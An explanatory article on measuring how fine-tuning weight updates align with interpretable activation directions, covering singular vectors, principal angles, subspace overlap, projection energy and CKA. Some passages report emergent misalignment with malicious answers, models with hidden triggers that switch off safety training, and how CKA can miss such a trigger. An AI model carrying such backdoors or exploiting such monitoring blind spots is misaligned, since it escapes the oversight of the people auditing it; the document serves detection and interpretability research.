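# Measuring the overlap between weight updates and activation directions

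## What does it mean to compare a weight update with an activation direction?

A large language model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are numbers that the model computes afresh for every text it processes. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, changes the weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside such models, mostly study the activations. They often describe a concept such as truthfulness, or a behaviour such as refusing a request, as a direction among the activations. Overlap measures how much of the change in the weights lies along directions to which researchers have already attached a meaning.

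### Weight matrices and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside the model, each token has an activation vector, a list of d numbers. The number d is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A weight matrix W turns an activation vector a into the output Wa, and each entry of Wa is a weighted sum of the entries of a.

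A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, arranges its matrices around a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this total the residual stream. It starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer adds to it twice. First comes an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and then an MLP block, which processes each token by itself. If z stands for the values inside a block just before its last matrix, the stream after layer ℓ is, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets it out,

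h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp.

Researchers say a block "reads" from the residual stream when a matrix multiplies the stream to produce the block's input, and "writes" to the stream when a matrix's output is added to it.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If you rotated the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave the same. A single coordinate therefore has no fixed meaning. Rotation preserves the angle between two vectors in the stream, which is why overlap measures use angles.

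### The update and its singular directions

The weight update ΔW is a weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the same matrix before fine-tuning. For a given input a, fine-tuning changes the matrix's output by ΔWa.

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes W and learns only a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW starts at zero. On GPT-3, whose width is 12,288, a rank r of one or two was enough for the tasks tested. A square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries, and a rank-one update to it has 24,576 trainable numbers.

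Any update, whichever way training produced it, has a singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the v vectors. The strengths σ are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. A single term applied to an activation a gives σ(vᵀa)u. The inner product vᵀa measures how much of the activation lies along the input direction v. The term multiplies this amount by σ and outputs the result along the output direction u. The v vectors therefore form the update's read side, which determines when and how strongly each term acts, and the u vectors form its write side, which determines what each term adds.

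Reversing the signs of u and v together leaves the term unchanged, so a comparison that uses u alone has to ignore its sign. In a rank-one LoRA, B and A are multiples of u and vᵀ. At higher ranks, the columns of B span the same space as the u vectors, but no single column need match any of them.

### Where activation directions come from

The simplest way to find an activation direction is the difference of means, which is the model's average activation on texts that show a concept minus its average activation on texts that lack it. A probe is a linear classifier trained to detect the concept. It is a vector w, and its score on an activation h is wᵀh. A steering vector is any vector d that an experimenter adds to the stream while the model runs, replacing h by h + αd, to change the model's behaviour. Many steering vectors are differences of means, some are reused probes, and gradient descent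 can also learn one directly.

Sparse autoencoders work without labelled examples. They are auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a dictionary of 2.1 million features for one layer of GPT-4o.

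Several directions together span a subspace, and if researchers have assigned meanings to them, the set is an interpretable basis. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, selected the features whose activity differed most between safe and unsafe responses, reduced their directions to an orthogonal set, and initialized LoRA's B matrix in the subspace they span. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a model process the same response after two instructions, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. Because the response was identical, the differences in activation reflected which speaker the instruction described. The main directions of these differences span a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

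The direction that best reads a concept can differ from the direction that best changes it. Suppose a concept adds y to the first coordinate of an activation, while an unrelated fluctuation adds n to both coordinates, so that h = (y + n, n). The difference of means points along (1, 0), because the concept changes only the first coordinate. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels n and leaves y. The two vectors are 45 degrees apart, and either could reasonably be called "the direction" for the concept.

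Real models show the same split between probing and steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions running from a probe that corrects for such shared variation to the plain difference of means. They tested these directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding the side effect on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. The best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did, but it steered sentiment about as well.

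Conversely, a LoRA can steer behaviour effectively even when its output direction detects a concept only slightly better than a random direction does. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) used the output directions learned by rank-one LoRAs, which had steered behaviour effectively, as detectors for eleven concepts. Averaged over layers, these directions classified 70 to 74% of prompts correctly, compared with 66 to 68% for random directions and 93 to 97% for purpose-built probes. Guessing would be right about half the time, so both the LoRA and random directions carried some information about the concepts. At the best single layer, the LoRA directions reached 90 to 97% and random directions reached 85 to 96%.

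Steering with a difference of means has almost no effect on some concepts. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering an eight-billion-parameter Llama model toward a continent raised the target probability by 0.77, while steering toward concepts involving odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. The paper's explanation is that a model can hold a concept in a nonlinear form, which no single direction captures.

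Each term in the singular value decomposition of a weight update has a vector v that filters the input, as a probe does, and a vector u that the model adds, as it would a steering vector. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) draws the same parallel for LoRA, with A holding the concept detectors and B the steering directions. It is therefore natural to compare v with a probe, and u with a steering vector or difference of means. A study that reports overlap with "the truthfulness direction" without saying how it found that direction omits a detail that could change the result.

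### Which vectors share a space

The angle between two vectors is meaningful only if both are in the same space. Nearly all the directions described so far are in the residual stream, and each weight matrix has only its input or its output there.

| Matrix | Input comes from | Output goes to | Comparable with a residual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention query, key, value | residual stream | the inside of an attention head | v |
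| Attention output | the inside of the heads | residual stream | u |
| MLP gate, up | residual stream | the MLP's neurons | v |
| MLP down | the MLP's neurons | residual stream | u |

Comparing the wrong pair of vectors often causes an error because their lengths differ. An MLP, for example, commonly has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The mistake is easier to miss with attention matrices. Many are square, so the u vectors of a query update have exactly as many entries as a residual direction, and a program will compute their cosine without an error. That cosine is meaningless because, in the basic form of attention, only the inner products between queries and keys affect the result. Rotating a head's queries and keys together would therefore change the cosine without changing the model's behaviour.

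There are valid ways to avoid the table's restrictions. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices gives a single matrix whose input and output are both in the stream, so both sides of its update can be compared with directions there. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the update to this product in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. After fine-tuning on photographs of flowers, the top singular vectors matched plant concepts such as "camelia flower". Comparing two updates to the same matrix is also valid on either side, since their u vectors share one space and their v vectors another. *CoRe-MoE* (2026) does this for LoRAs trained on different tasks, scoring the input and output sides separately for all seven matrix types.

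Normalisation complicates even the correct pairings. Transformers rescale the stream before each block reads it, so the v vectors apply to the rescaled version. Elhage and colleagues show that one can fold this step into the reading matrix, except for an overall scale that varies with the input. Some models also normalise a block's output. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so a u vector from the down matrix is not exactly what the stream receives. The layer also matters, because a direction extracted after layer 20 fits most directly with what layer 20 writes and what the attention block of layer 21 reads.

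Measuring how strongly a weight update writes along an activation direction does not show which inputs the update responds to. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers built a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The fine-tuning update projected onto that direction 2.9 times as strongly as onto random ones, but it wrote along the direction in response to different inputs than the edit did. The pattern of weights along the direction changed in a way nearly perpendicular to the change that would have undone the edit, with a mean cosine of 0.071.

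### Why researchers measure the overlap

One reason to compare a weight update with an activation direction is to explain what fine-tuning did, which can be hard to tell from the training data. Models that learn to write insecure code sometimes start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the features whose activity rose most after such training and found one that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. That analysis compared activations, so finding that the weight update lay along the same direction would link the behaviour to what training had changed in the weights.

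Auditing is a more practical use. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, assume an auditor who has the weights before and after fine-tuning but not the training data. They take the top 20 u vectors from every attention-output and MLP-down update and record how closely the model's activations normally align with each. They then flag any input whose alignment falls outside the normal range. On models with a hidden trigger that switches off their safety training, the method caught 93 to 100% of triggered responses, with false alarms below 1%. Detection was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, ranging from 36 to 95%. The directions in this method come from the update, and they are interpreted afterwards by examining the inputs that produce unusual alignment.

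The third use, and the most important for theory, is to decide whether training reused a mechanism that the model already had. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, include the comparison in their definition of when fine-tuning "recruits" a persona direction. The model must become broadly misaligned and, relative to a control run, both its activations and its weight update must move toward that direction. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, LoRA on insecure code met this definition, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned compared with 3.4% for LoRA.

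In that case behaviour and geometry agreed, but often they do not, and the conclusion then depends heavily on how one interprets a low score. Hsu and colleagues compared the output directions of their rank-one LoRAs with steering vectors taken from probes for the same tasks. The average absolute cosine was between 0.01 and 0.05 for every task and model, yet the two methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained steering vectors to make a model treat a codename as a known function. These vectors had very low cosines with the obvious candidate, the activation for the real function minus the activation for the codename. Vectors from separate training runs also barely resembled one another.

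When the overlap is low, training may have reached the same mechanism through a different vector, or it may have built a different mechanism that produces similar behaviour. The cosine alone cannot distinguish these cases, so concluding from a low overlap that the original mechanism is absent assumes the second.

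## What do principal angles, projection energy and other overlap measures compute?

The cosine is the simplest overlap measure, and the others build on it. For two vectors a and b,

cos θ = aᵀb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Its square is the share of a's squared length that lies along b. A cosine of 0.05, the top of the range that Hsu and colleagues found between LoRA output directions and steering vectors, therefore corresponds to a share of 0.25%.

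For a rank-one update, one cosine with u and one with v describe everything except the strength. An update of higher rank has several directions on each side, and comparing them one at a time can mislead. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, point out that a LoRA's two matrices are not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A),

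so BR and R⁻¹A produce exactly the same update as B and A. This is why the individual columns of B need not match the u vectors.

Singular vectors remove most, but not all, of this freedom. If two strengths are equal, you can rotate the two u vectors within their plane, rotate the v vectors to match, and the decomposition is still valid. Nearly equal strengths cause a similar problem in practice. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) derives how singular vectors respond to a small change in ΔW, and the response grows as the gap between the squared strengths shrinks. Two training runs could therefore learn almost the same update and still have top singular vectors with a low cosine. The plane containing the top two singular vectors is much more stable as long as the third strength is clearly smaller, which is a good reason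 to compare subspaces.

### Principal angles

Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973) defines them one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. For example, two adjacent walls of a room share the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is the angle of the corner.

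Finding the angles does not require a search. Björck and Golub proved that their cosines are the singular values of a small matrix. For the write side of an update and an interpretable basis, the procedure is:

1. Decompose ΔW and place k of its u vectors, usually the strongest, in the columns of a matrix U.
2. Convert the m activation directions into perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same subspace, and place them in the columns of a matrix Q.
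3. Multiply to get UᵀQ, a k × m table of inner products, and compute its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on.
4. Take θᵢ = arccos sᵢ. The number of angles is the smaller of k and m.

Steering vectors for related concepts can have high cosines with one another, so without the second step their common part would count more than once. A single activation direction d of length one makes only one principal angle with the update's subspace. The cosine of that angle is ‖Uᵀd‖, the length of d's projection onto the subspace.

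The angles are always unique, even when the vectors that attain them are not. Small angles are hard to compute accurately from their cosines, which barely change near 0°, so Björck and Golub compute them from their sines. The problem is worse in the low-precision number formats common in model training. In bfloat16, for instance, every cosine above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so angles below about 3.6° become indistinguishable from zero. Björck and Golub's error analysis also shows that angles become less reliable as the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of either input matrix grows. Very weak directions in an update can therefore make its angles sensitive to small errors in the weights.

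Several recent papers apply this procedure to pairs of updates on the read side. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) takes the top k v vectors of each update. It interprets an angle near 0° as a direction that both updates share, and an angle near 90° as a direction present in one update and nearly absent from the other. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning updates with the same construction and interprets the angles individually.

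The full list of principal angles is the most complete description of how two subspaces lie relative to each other. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, show that any distance between subspaces of equal dimension must be a function of these angles if it stays the same when both subspaces are rotated together. They list nine such distances. Each summarizes the angles differently, so researchers who use different distances can reach different conclusions about the same pair of subspaces.

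### Subspace overlap

The most common summary in work on LoRA is the average squared cosine:

overlap = (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_p²) / p = ‖UᵀQ‖_F² / p,

where p is the smaller of k and m. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so you can compute the overlap by squaring every entry of UᵀQ, adding them up and dividing by p. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one.

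Hu and colleagues used this formula in the LoRA paper to compare two training runs. Their measure φ(i, j) takes the top i singular vectors from one run and the top j from the other, and divides by the smaller of i and j. They computed it from the A matrices, so it compares read sides, and they noted that the B matrices could be used instead. But the singular vectors of A are not the same as those of the product BA. If you keep all r directions and B has full rank, both sets span the same space. If you keep fewer, the strongest directions in A may not be the strongest in the update, because B can amplify a direction that is weak in A.

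*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of this measure to compare LoRAs that train small models to imitate larger reasoning models. It takes the top 16 u vectors of the whole update BA and averages the overlap over weight matrices, weighting each matrix by ‖ΔW‖_F so that matrices that changed more count for more. It also extends the measure to groups of LoRAs. Each LoRA has a projector UUᵀ, the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside that LoRA's subspace. The paper averages these projectors and keeps the eigenvectors of the average whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.5. For each of these eigenvectors, the share of its squared length that lies inside a LoRA's subspace, averaged across the group, is more than half.

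In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to the u vectors and call it "mode subspace overlap". They choose the number of directions differently. For each matrix separately, they keep the fewest directions whose squared strengths add up to at least a chosen fraction η of the total.

Papers do not name these distances consistently. The LoRA paper by Hu and colleagues describes φ as based on the Grassmann distance, but its appendix derives φ from a "Projection Metric", d = √(p − Σsᵢ²). Ye and Lim call this formula the chordal distance. They use "Grassmann distance" for √(Σθᵢ²) and "projection distance" for the sine of the largest angle. The LoRA appendix also incorrectly gives φ as (1 − d²)/p, but its definition of d implies 1 − d²/p.

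Papers can even be unclear about whether they use left or right singular vectors. The main text of the LoRA paper uses right singular vectors, but its appendix says left. Ponkshe and colleagues say they build their safety subspace from right singular vectors, but their notation uses left ones. The formula and matrix shapes are a safer guide than the wording.

### Projection energy

Subspace overlap counts every direction it keeps equally, however strong or weak. Projection energy weights each direction by its squared strength:

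E = ‖QQᵀΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖_F² = Σ σᵢ²‖Qᵀuᵢ‖² / Σ σᵢ².

Here QQᵀ is the projector onto the interpretable basis, and ‖Qᵀuᵢ‖² is the share of the i-th output direction that lies inside it. Ponkshe and colleagues call E the "energy-kept ratio". For the read side, the projector goes on the right of ΔW and the v vectors replace the u vectors.

Projection energy has the same form as R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for a regression that predicts one set of activations from another. Replacing the predicted activations with ΔW and the predictors with the activation directions yields E. E therefore measures how well linear combinations of the activation directions can reproduce the columns of ΔW.

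Computing E for a LoRA doesn't require building the full matrix BA. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* uses the identity that ‖BA‖_F² is the sum of the diagonal entries of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), a product of two r × r matrices. Replacing B with QᵀB gives the numerator of E.

A small example shows how far overlap and energy can diverge. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be perpendicular directions of length one in the residual stream. Suppose that an update writes along e₁ with strength 3 and along e₂ with strength 1, and that the activation direction of interest is

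d = (e₂ + e₃)/√2.

The update's subspace contains e₁ and e₂. The inner products of d with them are 0 and 1/√2, and their squares add up to 0.5. Half of d's squared length therefore lies in the update's subspace, and the principal angle is 45°.

The update's total squared strength is 3² + 1² = 10. The e₁ term contributes nothing along d, and the e₂ term contributes 1² × 0.5 = 0.5, so the projection energy is 0.5/10, or 5%.

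The overlap of 0.5 measures how much of d lies in the span of the update's directions, regardless of their strengths. The energy of 5% measures how much of the update lies along d, so it depends on those strengths. If you swap the two strengths, so that the update writes along e₂ with strength 3, the overlap stays at 0.5 and the energy rises to 45%.

For a single activation direction, the energy cannot exceed the overlap multiplied by the strongest term's share of the total energy. Here that limit is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, which the swapped update reaches. A low overlap computed from all of an update's directions therefore guarantees low energy, but a high overlap does not guarantee high energy. Supporting the claim that fine-tuning mainly changed refusal requires a high projection energy or a similar measure, while supporting the claim that an update cannot write along the refusal direction at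 all requires an overlap close to zero.

The two kinds of number also differ in real updates. Kim and colleagues found a region common to several LoRAs that spans roughly 5 to 8 of the 16 update directions, averaged with the weighting described above. An unweighted version of the region contains 47 to 72% of the update's energy.

### What an average hides

With a larger interpretable basis, subspace overlap is an average over several angles, so very different arrangements can have the same overlap. The table below compares the update from the example, which has strengths 3 and 1 along e₁ and e₂, with three two-dimensional targets.

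| Target subspace | Principal angles | Subspace overlap | Average unsquared cosine | Projection energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₃ | 0°, 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| e₂ and e₃ | 0°, 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| (e₁ + e₃)/√2 and (e₂ + e₄)/√2 | 45°, 45° | 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% |

All three targets have an overlap of 0.5. In the first two, the update contains one target direction completely and has no overlap with the other. In the third, it contains no target direction exactly but overlaps each of the two by half. If the two directions represented refusal and politeness, for example, an update that wrote only along refusal would be a quite different finding from one that wrote partly along both.

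The first two rows have the same angles and differ only in whether the match involves the update's strong direction or its weak one. Kornblith and colleagues object to activation similarity measures that ignore scale for the same reason. Such measures give the same score whether two networks match only in their largest components or only in their smallest.

Some papers report just one angle. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) measures the separation between the gradients of different tasks as the squared sine of their smallest principal angle. By this measure, the first two targets in the table have a separation of 0 from the update, as identical subspaces would, and the third has a separation of 0.5. The smallest angle shows whether two subspaces share any direction, but not how many they share.

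The detail lost by combining the angles into one number can matter in practice. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) studied classifiers that assign data to one of several subspaces. The chance of a wrong assignment depended more on the individual angles than on the chordal distance, which is an aggregate like subspace overlap.

### Sign and pairing

Principal angles, subspace overlap and projection energy do not depend on the sign of an update. If one update pushes the model toward refusal and another is its negative, their subspaces are identical, their overlap is 1, and both have the same projection energy along any direction.

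An identity from Kornblith and colleagues helps explain this. Applied to orthonormal bases, it shows that ‖UᵀQ‖_F² equals the inner product of the projectors UUᵀ and QQᵀ, each treated as a long list of numbers. When the subspaces have equal dimensions, subspace overlap is the cosine between these lists. Reversing u leaves uuᵀ unchanged, so the projector does not encode sign. It also does not encode strengths or the v vectors.

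The cosine of two whole updates keeps this information. It treats each matrix as one long vector:

cos(ΔW, ΔW′) = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (‖ΔW‖_F ‖ΔW′‖_F).

In terms of singular directions, with primes marking the second update, the numerator is

Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢ σ′ⱼ (uᵢᵀu′ⱼ)(vᵢᵀv′ⱼ).

Two terms contribute to this sum only if they match on both the write side and the read side. An update and its negative have a cosine of −1.

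The cosine also depends on which inputs each update connects to which outputs. Suppose that f₁ responds to questions about medicine and f₂ to questions about law, that writing along e₁ makes answers more formal, and that writing along e₂ makes them shorter. The update e₁f₁ᵀ + e₂f₂ᵀ makes medical answers formal and legal answers short. The update e₁f₂ᵀ + e₂f₁ᵀ makes legal answers formal and medical answers short. The two updates have the same write subspace and the same read subspace, so the subspace overlap is 1 on each side, but the cosine between them is 0. The fine-tuning experiment described earlier is a less extreme case of the same problem, because the update wrote strongly along a steering direction but in response to different inputs than the original edit.

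The whole-update cosine requires two updates to the same matrix, so it cannot compare an update with an activation direction alone. It can also hide a small component that both updates share. If an identical component accounts for 10% of each update's energy and the remainders are perpendicular to each other, the cosine is only 0.1.

### How many directions to keep

Every subspace measure depends on how many directions the analyst keeps. In the first worked example, keeping only the strongest direction, e₁, gives an overlap with d of 0, and keeping both gives 0.5. Because e₁ alone holds 90% of the energy, raising the threshold η from 0.90 to 0.95 under the rule that Ponkshe and colleagues use adds the second direction and changes the overlap from 0 to 0.5.

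Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in every direction. If an analyst keeps all of those directions, U spans the entire residual stream and its overlap with any interpretable basis is 1. Projection energy avoids the choice of how many directions to keep because it includes all of them, weighted by strength. It still depends on the size of the interpretable basis, since adding a direction to the basis can raise the energy but never lower it.

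Subspaces of different dimensions cause a related difficulty. Subspace overlap divides by the smaller dimension, so enlarging the larger subspace can never lower the score, and it raises the score expected by chance. Ye and Lim observe that the main subspaces of two matrices at a given noise level usually differ in dimension. Their extension of the Grassmann distance to such cases compares the smaller subspace with the nearest subspace of the same dimension inside the larger one, so it is zero whenever the larger subspace contains the smaller. They also construct a distance that uses the furthest such subspace instead and is zero only if the two original subspaces are the same.

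One guide to the choice is the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions carry most of an update's energy. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* uses the version

(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

The effective rank equals the ordinary rank when all strengths are equal, and 1 when a single direction has all the energy. For strengths 3 and 1, it is 10²/82, or about 1.2, although the rank is 2. A comparison that keeps many more directions than the effective rank counts directions that hardly affect the weights as much as the strongest ones. No single cutoff is right for every purpose, and a cutoff between two nearly equal strengths gives an unstable subspace. Reporting the score over a range of cutoffs, as Hu and colleagues did, shows how the score depends on the cutoff.

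### Squared and unsquared cosines

Papers also differ on whether to square the cosines before averaging them. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, define the overlap of two unit vectors as their squared inner product, which is consistent with the LoRA formula. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which compares subspaces of a Llama model's activations across tasks, averages the unsquared cosines. Both versions run from 0 to 1 and equal 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger, so readers can't tell from the scale of a published figure which version it uses. Kornblith and colleagues list both as measures of activation similarity. They add that the squared version has an older name, Yanai's GCD measure, and that some statistical packages report the undivided sum of squared cosines as Pillai's trace.

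The difference between the squared and unsquared averages is largest for low scores, which are common in this field. Take two 16-dimensional subspaces in which all 16 cosines equal 0.2. The average squared cosine is 0.04 and the average unsquared cosine is 0.2. If instead one cosine is 0.8 and the other 15 are zero, the squared average is still 0.04, but the unsquared average is 0.05. In general, the unsquared average lies between the squared average and its square root. You cannot convert one into the other without the individual angles, so a score of 0.2 in one paper may mean less overlap than a score of 0.1 in another.

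### The comparison in the LoRA paper

Hu and colleagues introduced their measure to explain why very small ranks worked so well. When they adapted GPT-3's query and value matrices, rank 1 reached 73.4% accuracy on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, and rank 64 reached 73.5%. They wanted to know whether the extra directions in the rank-64 LoRA had learned anything useful.

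Hu and colleagues trained one LoRA of rank 8 and another of rank 64 from the same pretrained model, and computed φ(i, j) for many combinations of i and j. In layer 48 of 96, only the top directions of the two runs overlapped strongly. For both the query and the value matrices, the runs shared a one-dimensional subspace with a similarity above 0.5, which corresponds to an angle below 45°. They concluded that the top directions were the most useful and that the others might be mostly random noise accumulated during training. They reported similar results for other layers.

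They next compared two rank-64 runs with different random seeds. The runs shared more directions in the query matrix than in the value matrix, which suggested that the query update needed a higher rank. Consistent with this, adapting the query matrix alone gave higher accuracy at rank 4 than at rank 1. As a baseline, they applied the same measure to two random Gaussian matrices, which had no singular directions in common.

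The experiment established the practice of comparing fine-tuning runs by the subspaces of their updates, and it is good evidence that separate runs can find similar input directions. But it used no activation directions with known meanings, so it did not show what those input directions represented. It also used only the A matrices, so it did not show whether the two runs' updates produced similar outputs in response to those inputs.

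In the same paper, Hu and colleagues compared the update with the original weights. For a rank-4 update to the query matrix W, they projected W onto the update's input and output subspaces. The result had a Frobenius norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the top four directions of W itself. The update's own norm was 6.91, more than 20 times the norm of the projected W. They inferred that LoRA amplifies features that the model already has but does not emphasise. For a rank-64 update, the ratio was only about 2.

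These figures are norms, so they look larger than the equivalent energies. The full norm of W was 61.95, so 0.32 is about 0.5% of the norm but only 0.003% of the squared norm. The amplification claim therefore concerns a very small part of W, although 0.32 is well above the random comparison.

The paper also reports that the subspace overlap between the update's top four directions and the top 10% of W's directions barely exceeded 0.2. It takes this as evidence that the update lies mostly outside the directions that W emphasises. That is a fair reading, but four random directions would score about 0.1, so the overlap was up to about twice the level expected by chance.

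The table below sets out the measures in this section for an update's write side, except for the last row, which uses both sides.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of two vectors | How closely do one update direction and one activation direction agree? | The update's other directions, and all strengths. The sign has no meaning for u alone. |
| Principal angles | Which directions do two subspaces share, and how closely? | Sign, strength, and which input leads to which output |
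| Smallest principal angle | Do the subspaces share any direction at all? | The same, and how many directions they share |
| Subspace overlap | How much of the smaller subspace lies in the larger, on average? | Sign, strength, pairing of inputs with outputs, and the individual angles |
| Projection energy | How much of the update's squared strength lies in the interpretable basis? | Sign, pairing, the update's overall size, and which activation directions account for the score |
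| Signed cosine of two whole updates | Do two updates change the same matrix in the same way? | Overall size, and small components that both updates share |

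## What can centered kernel alignment (CKA) show about a weight update?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activations of two models on the same inputs. Principal angles and projection energy come directly from the weights, but CKA measures a weight update only through its effects on activations for the inputs you choose. Researchers in this field mainly use it to estimate how much fine-tuning changed each layer.

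To apply CKA to a weight update, you run the same n inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning. At one layer, you record one activation per input, such as the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. The activations from before fine-tuning form the rows of a matrix X, and those from after form the rows of Y. You then subtract each column's average from that column, which is the centering in the name.

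The product XXᵀ is an n × n table of inner products, which shows how similar the model's activations are for each pair of inputs. Linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced as a measure for neural networks in 2019, is the cosine between the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each treated as one long list of numbers. It can also be written as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two tables are the same apart from overall scale.

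CKA only compares how inputs relate to one another, so it can stay at 1 even when an update changes the model. If the v vectors of an update are perpendicular to the activations of every chosen input, the update has no effect on those inputs. A model with a hidden trigger can therefore score close to 1 against the original when none of the inputs contains the trigger. If an update adds the same vector to every activation at a layer, as a steering vector does, centering removes that vector and the score at that layer is exactly 1.

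Rotating the activations also leaves CKA unchanged because, as Raju (2026) points out in *Geometric Stability*, (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ for any rotation Q. Fine-tuning could in principle rotate the whole activation space so that the refusal direction ended up where the politeness direction had been, and CKA would still be 1. A CKA score between two models therefore cannot show which activation direction an update writes along. It also doesn't isolate the effect of a single ΔW, because the activations at a layer depend on the updates to every earlier layer too.

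### Why large components dominate

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the formula in terms of principal components. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to those before it. Every input has a score on every component. Let pᵢ be the list of scores on the i-th component of X, scaled to length one, and let λᵢ be proportional to that component's variance. With qⱼ and μⱼ as the equivalents for Y,

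CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (pᵢᵀqⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

The squared inner products resemble those in subspace overlap, but they compare patterns across inputs instead of directions in the residual stream. CKA also weights each one by the product of the two variances.

Suppose that activations have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and that the scores on the two axes are uncorrelated. If fine-tuning deletes the second axis, the first still matches perfectly, and

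CKA = (100 × 100) / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995.

The deletion removes about 1% of the variance but lowers the score by only 0.005%, because the formula squares the variances. The second axis may nevertheless carry the behaviour of interest, such as whether the model refuses a request. Other changes to the same activations give these scores:

| Change to the activations | CKA with the original |
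|---|---|
| Delete the axis with variance 1 | 0.99995 |
| Double the spread along the axis with variance 1 | 0.99955 |
| Delete the axis with variance 100 | 0.01 |
| Add the same vector to every activation | 1 |
| Rotate all activations together | 1 |

Large components affect CKA similarly outside toy examples. Raju found that removing only the leading principal component of a representation reduced its CKA with the original to 0.27. Raju also cites Cloos and colleagues (2025), who found that high-variance directions dominated CKA even when the task depended on lower-variance ones.

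The variances depend on the inputs as well as the model. Refusal will vary little across ordinary questions, so a change to it will barely affect the score. It will vary more if half the inputs are harmful requests. Choosing inputs that differ in the concept under study makes CKA more sensitive to that concept, although larger, unrelated components may still dominate the score.

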